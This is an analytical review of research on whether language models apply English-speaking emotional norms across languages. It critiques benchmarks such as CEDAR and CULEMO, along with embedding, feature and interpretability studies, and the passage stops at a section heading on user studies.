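When Marks and Vollberg had models rate their feelings about each sum of money separately, the models gave small amounts strong ratings and larger amounts only slightly stronger ones. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with the formula v = βx^ρ, where x is the amount, β is the rating for £1, and ρ shows how quickly the rating grows. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. For GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models they studied most closely, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20, so the models rated winning £10 only about 1.5 times as good as winning £1.

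When the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. GPT-5 nano rated winning £10 as feeling about 9.5 times as good as winning £1. The tilt towards gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and became a slight tilt towards losses in Kimi. Rating all the amounts together also required a different answer format, which might have encouraged the models to spread out their ratings. But ratings also became more proportional when the models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier ratings, so comparing amounts probably has an effect apart from the format.

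The same could happen with emotions. A model that rates friendliness on its own may put it near the top of the scale because friendliness is good, but make finer distinctions once it sees pride on the same list. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly tested this by having the models choose which of two emotions a person would express more strongly. When answering as European Americans, five of the six models still chose engaging emotions more often than disengaging ones, though the OpenAI model and DeepSeek did so only about 55 per cent of the time. The sixth, Gemini, now chose disengaging emotions slightly more often, in line with the human result. Rating emotions one at a time therefore explains part of the error, but probably not all of it.

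Changing the format could also make a model worse. When Qwen rated emotions one by one, its Latin American personas were more expressive than its American one, as in the human data. When it had to choose which of two people would be more expressive, it picked the Latin American only 2.4 per cent of the time. It's unclear which answer reflects Qwen's norm, or whether Qwen has a stable one.

Even consistent ratings might not predict what a model does. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A model's own feeling ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the sums did.

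## Model predictions compared with native speakers' labels

Most of the survey studies compared models' answers with answers people had given years earlier, sometimes to different questions. A benchmark of labelled scenes avoids this problem. Researchers describe a scene in several languages, ask native speakers of each language to choose from a list the emotion a person in the scene would feel, and treat the most common answer as correct for that language. They then give a model the same scene and list, and count how often it picks the native speakers' most common answer.

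In one such scene, you finish your urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues keep working. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili said they would feel amusement, but Japanese speakers said embarrassment. A model that answers "amusement" in every language matches native speakers in six of the seven languages but misses the Japanese norm.

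### How CEDAR's scenes were chosen

The scene comes from CEDAR, a benchmark that Dai, Shen and colleagues presented in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026). CEDAR has 1,566 scenes in each of seven languages, for a total of 10,962 items. Of the 1,566 scenes, 1,166 are text only and 400 come with a picture.

Dai and colleagues began with existing collections of cultural knowledge and everyday moral situations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to turn the entries into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone feels. They then used another model to rewrite the stories to address the reader as "you" and remove phrases that gave the emotion away. People checked 100 stories and found that the rewrite had worked in 93.

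Three models (GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then guessed the answer to each question in the role of a native speaker of each language. Dai and colleagues discarded a story if all three models disagreed within a language, or if the majority guess was the same in every language. They kept the stories whose guesses varied most from the roughly 7,000 remaining. At least five native speakers per language then labelled each scene with one of 14 emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, amusement, awe, contentment, desire, embarrassment, pain, relief or sympathy.

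People supplied the final labels, but only for scenes that passed a filter based on models' answers. Suppose Japanese and Americans feel differently about a scene, but the models give the same answer in all seven languages. The filter removes that scene, even though it is the clearest case of a model applying one norm everywhere. CEDAR therefore can't show how common such cases are.

The filter may also have distorted the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the 17 models that Dai and colleagues later tested. It favoured scenes where these two models changed their answer between languages, and some of those changes were probably mistakes.

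### Scores by language

The table shows the percentage of text-only scenes on which each of six of the models matched the native speakers' label. The last row shows the score for always giving the most common label in each language, calculated from the published label counts.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Chinese | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 40 | 50 | 43 |
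| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 43 | 46 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 34 | 50 | 44 | 48 | 38 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55 | 53 | 48 | 49 | 43 | 38 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | 57 | 50 | 44 | 46 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 49 | 39 | 47 | 41 | 43 | 36 |
| Most common label | 23 | 22 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Each did best in English, and five of the six did worst in Japanese. Claude scored 30 per cent in Japanese, barely better than it would have by answering "embarrassment" every time. Noisy labels don't seem to explain the low Japanese scores. Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers of each language label a sample of the text scenes, and agreement was 0.88 in both Japanese and English, where 1 is perfect.

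Dai and colleagues conclude that models have not learned non-Western emotional norms well enough. The Japanese scores fit this explanation, but Claude did much better in Arabic and Chinese than in Spanish, and GPT-4o's second-best language was Swahili. English also had an advantage because GPT-4.5 wrote the stories in English and then translated them, although native speakers checked the translations and rated a sample of them highly.

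Low scores in Japanese also don't show that a model is applying English-speaking norms. To show that, its wrong answers would have to match the English speakers' labels more often than chance. Dai and colleagues have the labels to check this but do not report the result.

### Too much amusement, too little embarrassment

Dai and colleagues also measured which emotions the models choose too often. For each emotion, they divided the number of times a model predicted it by the number of times native speakers chose it. They also grouped the emotions into the four quarters of Russell's circle, by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in arousal. For each quarter, they subtracted the native speakers' count from the model's and divided the result by the total number of scenes.

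Here are both measures for 100 invented scenes, with one emotion from each quarter.

| Emotion | Quarter | Native speakers | Model | Ratio | Quadrant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Pleasant, high arousal | 20 | 35 | 1.75 | +15% |
| Anger | Unpleasant, high arousal | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | +5% |
| Embarrassment | Unpleasant, low arousal | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | −20% |
| Contentment | Pleasant, low arousal | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0% |

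Neither measure shows whether the model was right about any particular scene. If it called ten contented people embarrassed and ten embarrassed people content, the errors would cancel out. The ratio can also look large for a rare emotion. A small Llama model predicted "pain" in the text scenes 5.89 times as often as native speakers chose it, but the speakers chose it for only about ten scenes per language.

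By the second measure, the models generally predicted high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. On text scenes, GPT-4o had a bias of +14.2 per cent for pleasant high-arousal emotions, and Claude had a bias of +10.6 per cent for unpleasant high-arousal ones. Claude's bias comes mostly from anger, which it predicted 2.8 times as often as native speakers chose it. GPT-4o's bias is less clearly about arousal. According to the published counts, about 9 of its 14 points come from overusing "happiness", which Russell's students placed almost exactly between high and low arousal. GPT-4o also chose contentment too rarely, but contentment is only modestly lower in arousal than happiness. This bias is hard to connect with the American preference for excitement, since excitement was not on the list.

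The Japanese result needs a similar correction. Models fell short by about 20 per cent on unpleasant low-arousal emotions in the Japanese text scenes, but not in other languages. Dai and colleagues take this to mean that models struggle with the quiet feelings of Japanese culture. But only two of the 14 emotions are both unpleasant and low-arousal. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 scenes and sadness for 70. A shortfall of 20 per cent is about 233 scenes, so even a model that never predicted sadness would have to miss embarrassment at least 163 times.

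Embarrassment is therefore the main emotion that the models underpredict, and it can make people blush, so it is not obviously a low-arousal emotion. It probably matters more that embarrassment depends on how other people see you. In the text scenes, with the seven languages combined, all 17 models predicted embarrassment less often than native speakers chose it, and 16 predicted amusement more often. The error matters most in Japanese because Japanese speakers chose embarrassment about twice as often as English speakers did.

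On English scenes, the models' totals for each quarter were close to the native speakers'. This is CEDAR's best evidence for an Anglophone norm. But even Claude, the most accurate of the 17 models in English, chose the wrong emotion for 38 per cent of the English text scenes.

### Japanese scenes with English instructions

If a model has learned Japanese norms along with the language, Japanese instructions should help it answer questions about Japanese scenes. Dai and colleagues tested this with two models. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B answered 30.46 per cent correctly with Japanese instructions and 44.14 per cent with English ones. With 400 scenes, a gap of nearly 14 points is too large to explain by chance. With Japanese instructions, Gemma did little better than the 27 per cent it would have scored by answering "contentment" every time.

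Dai and colleagues suggest that Japanese instructions may bring out stereotypes, or that models use English as an internal pivot. However, Arabic instructions also did better than Japanese ones, at 39.30 per cent. Neither a preference for English nor knowledge of Japan can easily explain this. The instructions include the list of emotions, so changing the language would also have changed the words Gemma could choose from. Something about the Japanese word list may have made it perform worse. Keeping the Japanese instructions and replacing only the list would help test this.

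### One answer for six countries

The 400 questions in *CULEMO* are shorter, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter. At least five people in each of six countries (the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico) chose their answers from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and "neutral". The benchmark's creators selected the situations by hand, from the web and with help from language models, but did not filter them by model predictions.

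The labels differed widely between countries, with the German and Indian labels matching on only 29 per cent of the questions and those of the closest pairs of countries on 55 per cent. The tests covered 11 models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but some of GPT-4's answers show what a single norm would look like.

The paper gives GPT-4's answers to seven example questions when it was told in English which country it lived in. For six of the questions, it gave the same answer for every country, and in four of those six the answer matched the American label. It predicted anger everywhere at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, which matched the American and Emirati labels, but the labels for the other four countries were neutral. It also predicted anger everywhere at an insult to someone's religion, although the American label was neutral. Seven examples are too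 few to show how often GPT-4 applied an American norm to every country, or how often it gave a uniform answer that differed from the American label.

The overall scores are harder to interpret because so many labels were neutral: 87 per cent in Germany, 58 per cent in the Emirates and 50.5 per cent in the United States. Ministral 8B, a small French model, had the best German score at 72 per cent, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 87 per cent. GPT-4 scored 50 per cent in German, apparently because it predicted emotions in situations where German respondents reported none in particular.

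The figure of 87 per cent neutral may not represent a German norm. Most respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and some may have chosen "neutral" when they were unsure or in a hurry. CEDAR has the opposite problem, because it offers no neutral option. A person who would feel nothing in particular still has to choose an emotion, and may settle for contentment, the most common label overall.

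*CULEMO* also reports that naming the country in the prompt helps models, by as much as 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables show GPT-4 scoring 40 per cent in Hindi with the country named and 41 per cent without. Averaged over the ten models and five non-English languages that appear in both tables, naming the country raised accuracy by about one point. Switching the prompt to English sometimes made a much larger difference. When told that it lived in Ethiopia, GPT-4 scored 54 per cent in English and 29 per cent in Amharic. This gap may reflect GPT-4's weak Amharic as much as any difference in norms.

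### Labels from the people who had the feelings

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) uses people's descriptions of events they had experienced, whereas CEDAR and *CULEMO* ask people to imagine what they would feel. The descriptions come from an international survey from the 1990s, in which students described a time when they felt each of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Turdubaeva and Lee took 5,250 of these events, 350 from each of 15 countries, and asked six models from 2024 to name the main emotion in each. The models answered as a person from each of the 15 countries in turn, which produced 472,500 answers.

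GPT-4o's average accuracy varied little with the persona, from 72 to 75 per cent, but ranged from 62 to 80 per cent depending on where the event came from. It was most accurate on events from Austria and Malawi and least accurate on those from China. Telling a DeepSeek model which country the writer came from changed its average accuracy by no more than about one percentage point for any country.

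On Chinese events, GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the Chinese persona (67 per cent) than with the others (59 to 65 per cent). But Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored lower on the same events with the Chinese persona than with any of the other 14. Some of GPT-4o's errors look cultural. One Chinese student was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China, and another was disgusted to see girls "dressed up like Americans". GPT-4o predicted joy for both when answering as an American, Australian, Bulgarian, Dutch or Indian person.

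Everything in this study was in English, including the translated events, so it provides no evidence about the effect of prompt language. It also did not collect answers from human readers, so when GPT-4o answers as an Indian person about a Chinese student's experience, we cannot compare its answer with those of Indian readers.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that models generally overuse high-arousal emotions. Dividing recall (the share of sad events that a model called sad) by precision (the share of its "sadness" answers that were correct) gives CEDAR's ratio. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 0.89 / 0.56, or about 1.6, for sadness and 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.6, for anger, so it overused sadness, the lower-arousal emotion, on these events. Which emotions a model overuses seems to depend on the model and the kind of text.

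### How strong the feeling is

A model may choose the right emotion but misjudge its strength. In *Limitations in cultural context*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked native Chinese speakers and both Chinese and international models to rate 200 Chinese words and 225 sentences. The models closely matched the speakers on whether a word or sentence was positive or negative, and did better than a traditional word list. But they generally exaggerated intensity, valence and arousal, especially for words about the senses and for ironic sentences.

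This is compatible with reports that models' ratings closely track people's. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of pictures correlated with people's at .89 for valence and .81 for arousal. But correlation doesn't measure exaggeration. If people rate three sentences 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is still perfect.

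Geng and colleagues suggest several causes, including models' lack of bodies and the exaggerated language in their training text. Comparing ratings can't separate these causes. Because the study used only Chinese material, it also doesn't show whether models are applying a more intense foreign norm or would exaggerate just as much in English.

### What a single label leaves out

None of these benchmarks can directly test whether models recognise mixed feelings, because each scene is given only one correct emotion. Suppose three of five people choose amusement for the scene with the office games and two choose embarrassment. The label is amusement, as it would be if all five had agreed. Keeping the minority votes would help, but they still wouldn't show whether the two people felt only embarrassment or all five felt both and had to pick one.

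Minority votes were common in CEDAR, where 6,477 of the 8,162 text items had a usable second label. Dai and colleagues rescored four models, accepting either of the two most common labels for each item. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken predictions. GPT-4o still did much better in English (0.76) than in Japanese (0.59). Claude scored 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese, although its original accuracy had been twice as high in English as in Japanese. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but many of Claude's Japanese errors were probably answers that some Japanese speakers had also given.

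A stricter method compares the full spread of people's answers with the spread of a model's. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) does this and finds that the two don't match, but its data are only in English.

Turdubaeva and Lee's data cleaning removed direct evidence of mixed feelings from the survey they used. They excluded more than a dozen answers such as "The same as in 'shame'", in which a student reported that one event had caused two of the emotions. Some of the remaining events also involved more than one emotion. One Chinese student felt guilty about kicking a classroom chair in anger. The five personas in the published example all answered "anger", which counted as an error even though the student had been angry too.

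### English words as categories

The lists of emotions are also a problem. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued since the 1980s that words such as "anger" and "disgust" name English concepts rather than neutral scientific categories. Polish, her first language, has no exact equivalent of "disgust", so Polish psychologists might have drawn up a different list of basic emotions. She proposes describing feelings with simpler ideas that she believes every language can express, such as wanting something or feeling something bad.

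Researchers who believe in basic emotions, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman, reply that people can have a feeling without having a word for it. They think humans share a small number of evolved emotions, identifiable by their expressions, bodily changes and typical causes, and that "anger" is a convenient name for a family of related states. *CULEMO* notes that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness, but on this account Tahitians can still be sad. Dai and colleagues took their 14 categories partly from Ekman and partly from a study of how the voice conveys emotion, which included a remote village in Bhutan.

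Even if Ekman is right about feelings, the reply doesn't resolve the problem with the benchmarks, because annotators and models choose between words. CEDAR translates "embarrassment" into Japanese as *hazukashisa*, which can also mean shame or shyness, and into Chinese as *ganga*, which is closer to awkwardness. The Japanese word's broader meaning could partly explain why speakers chose it so often. It probably isn't the full explanation, since the Spanish word *vergüenza* also covers shame, and Spanish speakers chose it for only 187 text scenes, compared with 248 for the narrower Chinese word and 326 for the Japanese one.

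A list of labels can also lack the emotion that matters. *CULEMO* tells annotators to count shame as guilt, although models in the 15-country study confused those two more than almost any other pair. One student in the original survey saw "very little difference" between them. CEDAR has no label for guilt or pride. If its annotators read about the woman who was promoted on the day her colleague received a warning, they could not record that she felt proud, guilty, or both.

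## How models represent emotion words internally

Dai and colleagues suggested that models might use English as an internal pivot, which could explain why Japanese instructions made one model worse at Japanese scenes. A model's answers can't confirm this, but researchers can examine the internals of published models. A model converts words into long lists of numbers. If it has learned Japanese emotion concepts, the numbers for Japanese emotion words should reflect which feelings Japanese speakers consider alike. If it has only learned Japanese labels for English concepts, the numbers should reflect which feelings English speakers consider alike.

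### Comparing two maps of emotion

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model computes for a word or sentence. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the list has 8,192 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and words that people use in similar contexts usually lie close together.

Each model sets up its space in its own way, so we can compare models by the relative distances between words but not by the words' coordinates. Havaldar and colleagues illustrated this with the distances from "joy" to four other emotions.

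| From joy to | English-only model | Multilingual model, English words | Spanish model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13.05 | 28.44 | 0.39 |
| Elation | 9.85 | 6.68 | 0.41 |
| Sadness | 12.55 | 28.48 | 0.37 |
| Happiness | 2.23 | 4.25 | 0.35 |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.83, because both models put happiness near joy, and anger and sadness far from it. The correlation between the English-only and Spanish columns is 0.60, because the Spanish model puts elation farther from joy than anger is. The small size of the Spanish numbers doesn't matter, since correlation ignores scale.

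The full test covered 271 emotions. For each one, Havaldar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two phrases, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful", and measured the distance from that average to the other emotions. They correlated those distances between two models or two languages, and averaged the correlations over all the emotions. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 design that turns text into embeddings and isn't built for conversation.

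| Language | Similarity to English, single-language models | Similarity to English, multilingual model | Similarity of the language to itself, single-language and multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.758 |
| Spanish | 0.222 | 0.628 | 0.318 |
| Chinese | 0.213 | 0.437 | 0.378 |
| Japanese | 0.055 | 0.485 | 0.332 |

The similarity of Japanese to English rose from 0.055 to 0.485. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages together anchors those languages' emotion words to English.

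### Similarity without a centre

A rising correlation between Japanese and English does not show which language changed. Japanese may have moved towards English, or both may have moved towards a common arrangement. The last column is better evidence that other languages moved towards English, because English words kept much the same arrangement in the multilingual model and words in the other languages did not.

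However, the single-language models also learned from different text. The English model, for instance, learned from books and stories, and the Chinese one from encyclopedias and news. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to study models that people use. Different text can't fully explain the Japanese result, because the Japanese and multilingual models both learned from the web and Wikipedia. But the models differed in other ways too.

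Havaldar and colleagues compared each language only with English. Comparing the other languages with each other would help show whether English is the hub of the multilingual model. If Japanese was close to English but not to Chinese or Spanish, English would be the hub. If Japanese was equally similar to all three, the languages would share a space with no centre.

The starting figure of 0.055 is also doubtful. In the single-language models, Spanish was hardly closer to English than Chinese was, which is odd if the measure reflects culture. Havaldar and colleagues repeated the test with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The single-language similarities became negative for all three languages (−0.219 for Spanish, −0.223 for Chinese and −0.05 for Japanese), while the multilingual ones barely changed. A cultural difference shouldn't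 depend on which distance measure is used, so the single-language figures may be low mostly because this method works badly on models that different teams built separately.

Translation also distorts the comparison, because the 271 English words became 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and only 210 in Chinese. When two English emotion words have the same Chinese translation, the distance between them in Chinese is zero, even if Chinese speakers distinguish the two emotions. This affects the single-language and multilingual models alike, so it can't easily explain the rise in similarity. Starting from an English list also leaves out Chinese emotion words with no English equivalent, which would most clearly show a Chinese way of dividing up feelings.

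### Pride and shame

Havaldar and colleagues also looked for a particular cultural difference. They expected pride to be more pleasant and more activated in English than in Japanese, and shame to be more unpleasant. To measure valence, they averaged the embeddings of five pleasant words into a point p and five unpleasant words into a point n. With m as the midpoint between them, the valence of any embedding x is roughly

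valence(x) = (x − m) · (p − n) / |p − n|

This is how far x lies along the line from unpleasant to pleasant. They built an arousal line the same way. As they had predicted, "I am proud" was slightly more pleasant in English, and "I am ashamed" was slightly more unpleasant. But pride was not higher in arousal in English, so they called the result inconclusive.

They then tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI text generator, on six scenes of praise or success, such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers." In English and in Japanese, they measured the probability GPT-3 gave to "I feel proud", "happy", "ashamed" or "embarrassed" as the next sentence. GPT-3 did not consistently give pride a higher probability in English or shame a higher probability in Japanese.

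The comparison was unfair because of how the researchers scored each feeling. GPT-3 produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they added up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Every extra token lowers the total, so every feeling will seem less likely in a language that needs more tokens. Comparing two feelings within each language removes part of this problem. After the award, the total for "proud" was 6.1 higher than for "embarrassed" in English and 13.6 higher in Japanese, which means pride was about 430 times as likely as embarrassment in English and 800,000 times as likely in Japanese.

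The Japanese gap was larger in all six scenes, the opposite of what the human research predicts. The size of these ratios suggests that they reflect the Japanese wording more than feelings. With "ashamed" instead of "embarrassed", the Japanese gap was larger in the three scenes about one's own success and smaller in the three about someone else's. These figures give no sign that GPT-3 had learned the Japanese pattern, but they also don't show that it had applied an American one.

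### How far human speakers agree

To judge whether a model represents Japanese emotion words too much like English ones, we need to know how similar the words are for people. In *Science* in 2019, Jackson and colleagues reported that the meanings of emotion words show both cultural variation and universal structure. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, a 2025 study, measured this mixture in English and Korean. Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs of emotions, drawn from a list of 57, on a scale from 0 to 100.

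The two groups' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72, so a model that arranged emotions as Koreans do would still look fairly English. Kwon and colleagues used different words and a different method from Havaldar and colleagues, so 0.72 isn't a target for the RoBERTa models. But it suggests that a rise from almost no similarity could reflect an improvement in the model's Japanese as well as a loss of Japanese culture.

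Kwon and colleagues treat 48 per cent of the variation (1 − 0.72²) as specific to one language. Some of that must be noise, because each pair received only about 16 ratings in English and 14 in Korean. Korean speakers rated happiness and regret as more alike than English speakers did, and guilt and shame as less alike. Both differences would appear if Korean speakers avoided the ends of the scale, so the first does not necessarily support the research on mixed emotions.

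Kwon and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the same task in both languages. The table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with people's.

| Model and prompt language | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o in Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 in English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 in Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

English and Korean speakers correlate with each other at about 0.72, so a model that copied English speakers exactly would correlate with Korean speakers at that level. With Korean prompts, the models correlated with Korean speakers only slightly more strongly. This is stronger evidence for an Anglophone default than the RoBERTa results, because it compares models with people from both groups.

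The models shifted a little towards the Korean ratings when prompted in Korean. When Kwon and colleagues predicted GPT-4o's ratings from the Korean and English ratings together, the weight on the Korean ratings rose from 0.135 with English prompts to 0.366 with Korean prompts. For Claude, it rose from 0.116 to 0.438. The English weights were still larger, at about 0.7. The design may favour English somewhat, because the researchers chose the 57 emotions in English and their 25 translators agreed on the Korean word only 66.5 per cent of the time on average.

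### Features that English and Chinese share

These similarity ratings come from models' answers to questions. For *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues instead examined the internal activity of two 2024 models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing.

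The analysis started with 26 emotions and the words people associate with each one in English and in Chinese. Each language's "emotion space" included every feature that responded to the ten or so closest words. In one Gemma layer, this selected 8,249 of 16,384 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,000 features, so overlap alone would mean little.

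The researchers therefore tested whether the shared features were useful by training a separate program to predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and better than features that belonged to neither emotion space. A program trained on either language also predicted ratings in the other, though less accurately than in its own. This is good evidence that the models use some of the same machinery for pleasant and unpleasant words in both languages. The drop in accuracy between languages could reflect differences in how the models represent them, but some of it may be because the Chinese and English raters used different scales.

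Wu and colleagues also steered the models by adding an emotion's features to their internal activity as they wrote. Gemma praised a moving painting before steering, but called it an insult when steered towards anger. The features therefore affect what a model writes. But each language had its own steering features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the English features for anger would produce anger that fits Chinese norms.

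### Valence and arousal across languages

In Wu's study, the features predicted valence better than arousal. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) found a similar pattern, at least for one pair of languages, when they compared English, Polish and French in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They used older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed position, rather than a language model. In each language, they found the direction along which people's ratings of words rise, then compared these directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

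The cosine between the English and Polish directions was 0.87 to 0.89 for valence and 0.79 to 0.82 for arousal. Sikora and colleagues conclude that languages mostly share valence and differ more in arousal. For Polish and French, though, the ranges were almost the same, at 0.64 to 0.75 for valence and 0.65 to 0.74 for arousal. The French ratings covered fewer than a thousand words, so the French directions are less certain.

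Sikora and colleagues also examined which words accounted for the differences. High arousal was associated more with killing and illness in Polish, and more with sightseeing and bright colours in English. Other groups of words were Polish towns or Québécois surnames, which reflect the text the embeddings were trained on and not anyone's feelings. They offer the differences as hypotheses to test on people. The agreement between languages needs similar caution, because the embedding method aligns the languages using pairs of translated words, which builds in some of the similarity.

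Results on how language models represent emotions internally depend on the method. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared each emotion's direction in artificial sentences with its direction in human-written texts in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Hindi. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.84 for both English and the other languages. The directions matched well, but the distances between emotions were less consistent, and in one model about half the layers distorted them severely.

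Reichman and colleagues also measured the post-trained version of the same Llama model and found averages of 0.93 for English and 0.94 for the other languages. In OLMo 2, an open American model, post-training raised the average from 0.88 to 0.90 for English and from 0.83 to 0.89 for the others. These figures fit Hu and colleagues' proposal that post-training hides cultural differences, since it brought every language closer to one set of directions. But the averages vary considerably, the study had no East Asian language, and the directions concern recognising emotion in a text, not norms about what to feel.

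Two 2026 studies differ on how much of this structure languages share. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted the internal signal that makes a model label the emotion in a text. The signals from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian pointed in very similar directions, and a signal from one language also worked in another. This similarity may reflect the shared task more than shared concepts, because the instruction to name the emotion is the same even where the right answer differs.

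*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) found much weaker agreement. The cosine similarity between valence directions was 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and only 0.16 for English and French. French was therefore closer to Spanish than to English, the opposite of what we would expect if English were the hub. However, the directions came from just nine emotion stories, so the figures could easily change with other stories. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of speech models, found that emotion-related neurons identified in one language often fail to generalise to others.

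Llama 3.3 70B seems to represent valence, or whether a word is positive or negative, better in Chinese than in Dutch. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, tested this by probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to see what information they contain. Accuracy reached about 90 per cent in the deeper layers with Chinese prompts, but with Dutch prompts it peaked at 74 per cent and ended at 59.

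The model with Chinese instructions saw Dutch words, and the model with Dutch instructions saw Chinese words in the Latin alphabet, because Yuan and colleagues wanted to imitate people judging unfamiliar words by their sound. Some of the Dutch words, such as "restaurant" and "intellect", are also English words, while Chinese words are often ambiguous without their characters. The correct answers came from English speakers' ratings. The result therefore shows which words Llama recognised more easily, and is little evidence about Chinese or Dutch emotional norms.

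### English in the middle layers

The best-known evidence for an English pivot concerns ordinary words rather than emotions. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. A model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is turned into a word. Wendler and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert every layer's output into word probabilities.

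In one task, the model had to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no suitable word stood out in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar for other target languages and in fill-in-the-blank questions.

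Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2 works with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others, rather than translating everything into English and back. Most of the numbers in the model's middle layers have little effect on the next word and can carry other information, including the context and the language of the answer. If the concepts do lie closer to English, a broad Japanese word such as *hazukashisa* might end up too close to "embarrassment" even if the model never produces the English word internally.

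Wendler and colleagues tested mostly simple nouns with obvious translations, such as "flower", so their results can't show whether models apply one culture's emotional norms in every language. They left the effect on emotional attitudes to future research. Llama 2 is also an old model, and an unusually large share of its training data was English. The effect might be weaker in models trained on less English, but they didn't test that either.

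### From representation to reply

Even if a model used the same emotion concepts in every language, it would not necessarily apply the same norms. Japanese and American people could agree that embarrassment resembles shame and is the opposite of pride, and still disagree about whether playing games at work is embarrassing. Most of the studies of embeddings and features measured how emotions relate to each other, while a survey or a benchmark such as CEDAR measures how events relate to emotions. A model can also use one concept of embarrassment to give different answers in Japanese and English if it keeps track of the language, as the middle layers of Llama 2 seem to do.

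Llama 2 70B also answered the mixed-emotion survey differently in English than in the other languages, so a model whose internal representations lean toward English can still give different answers in different languages.

The emotion a model recognises in a user's message need not be the one it expresses in its reply. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They had the model write stories about 171 emotions and extracted a direction, or vector, for each one. The main axis of these vectors correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. The study did not compare languages, but it gives a small hint that languages share these vectors. The five tokens that the "surprised" vector promoted most included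 a Chinese character used in words for shock.

Sofroniew and colleagues then chose eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message and again just before the reply began. The two sets of measurements were barely correlated (0.11), and those taken just before the reply predicted its emotional tone much better than the earlier ones (0.87 against 0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case, whatever the user felt.

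Claude's internal activity could therefore represent the promoted worker's guilt about her colleague while Claude prepares a warm reply that never mentions that guilt. Taking the same measurements on her message in English and in Japanese would show whether Claude prepares a different tone for each language or the same affectionate tone for both.

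## What assistants write when people tell them how they feel

People who confide in an assistant rarely ask it to rate emotions. They describe what happened, and the assistant's reply may name a feeling or pass over it, and may treat the feeling as reasonable or as something to fix. Replies are harder to judge than ratings because they can also be badly written. A Japanese user who dislikes a reply may be objecting to the quality of the Japanese, the attitude toward the feeling, or both.

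### The 2023 user study

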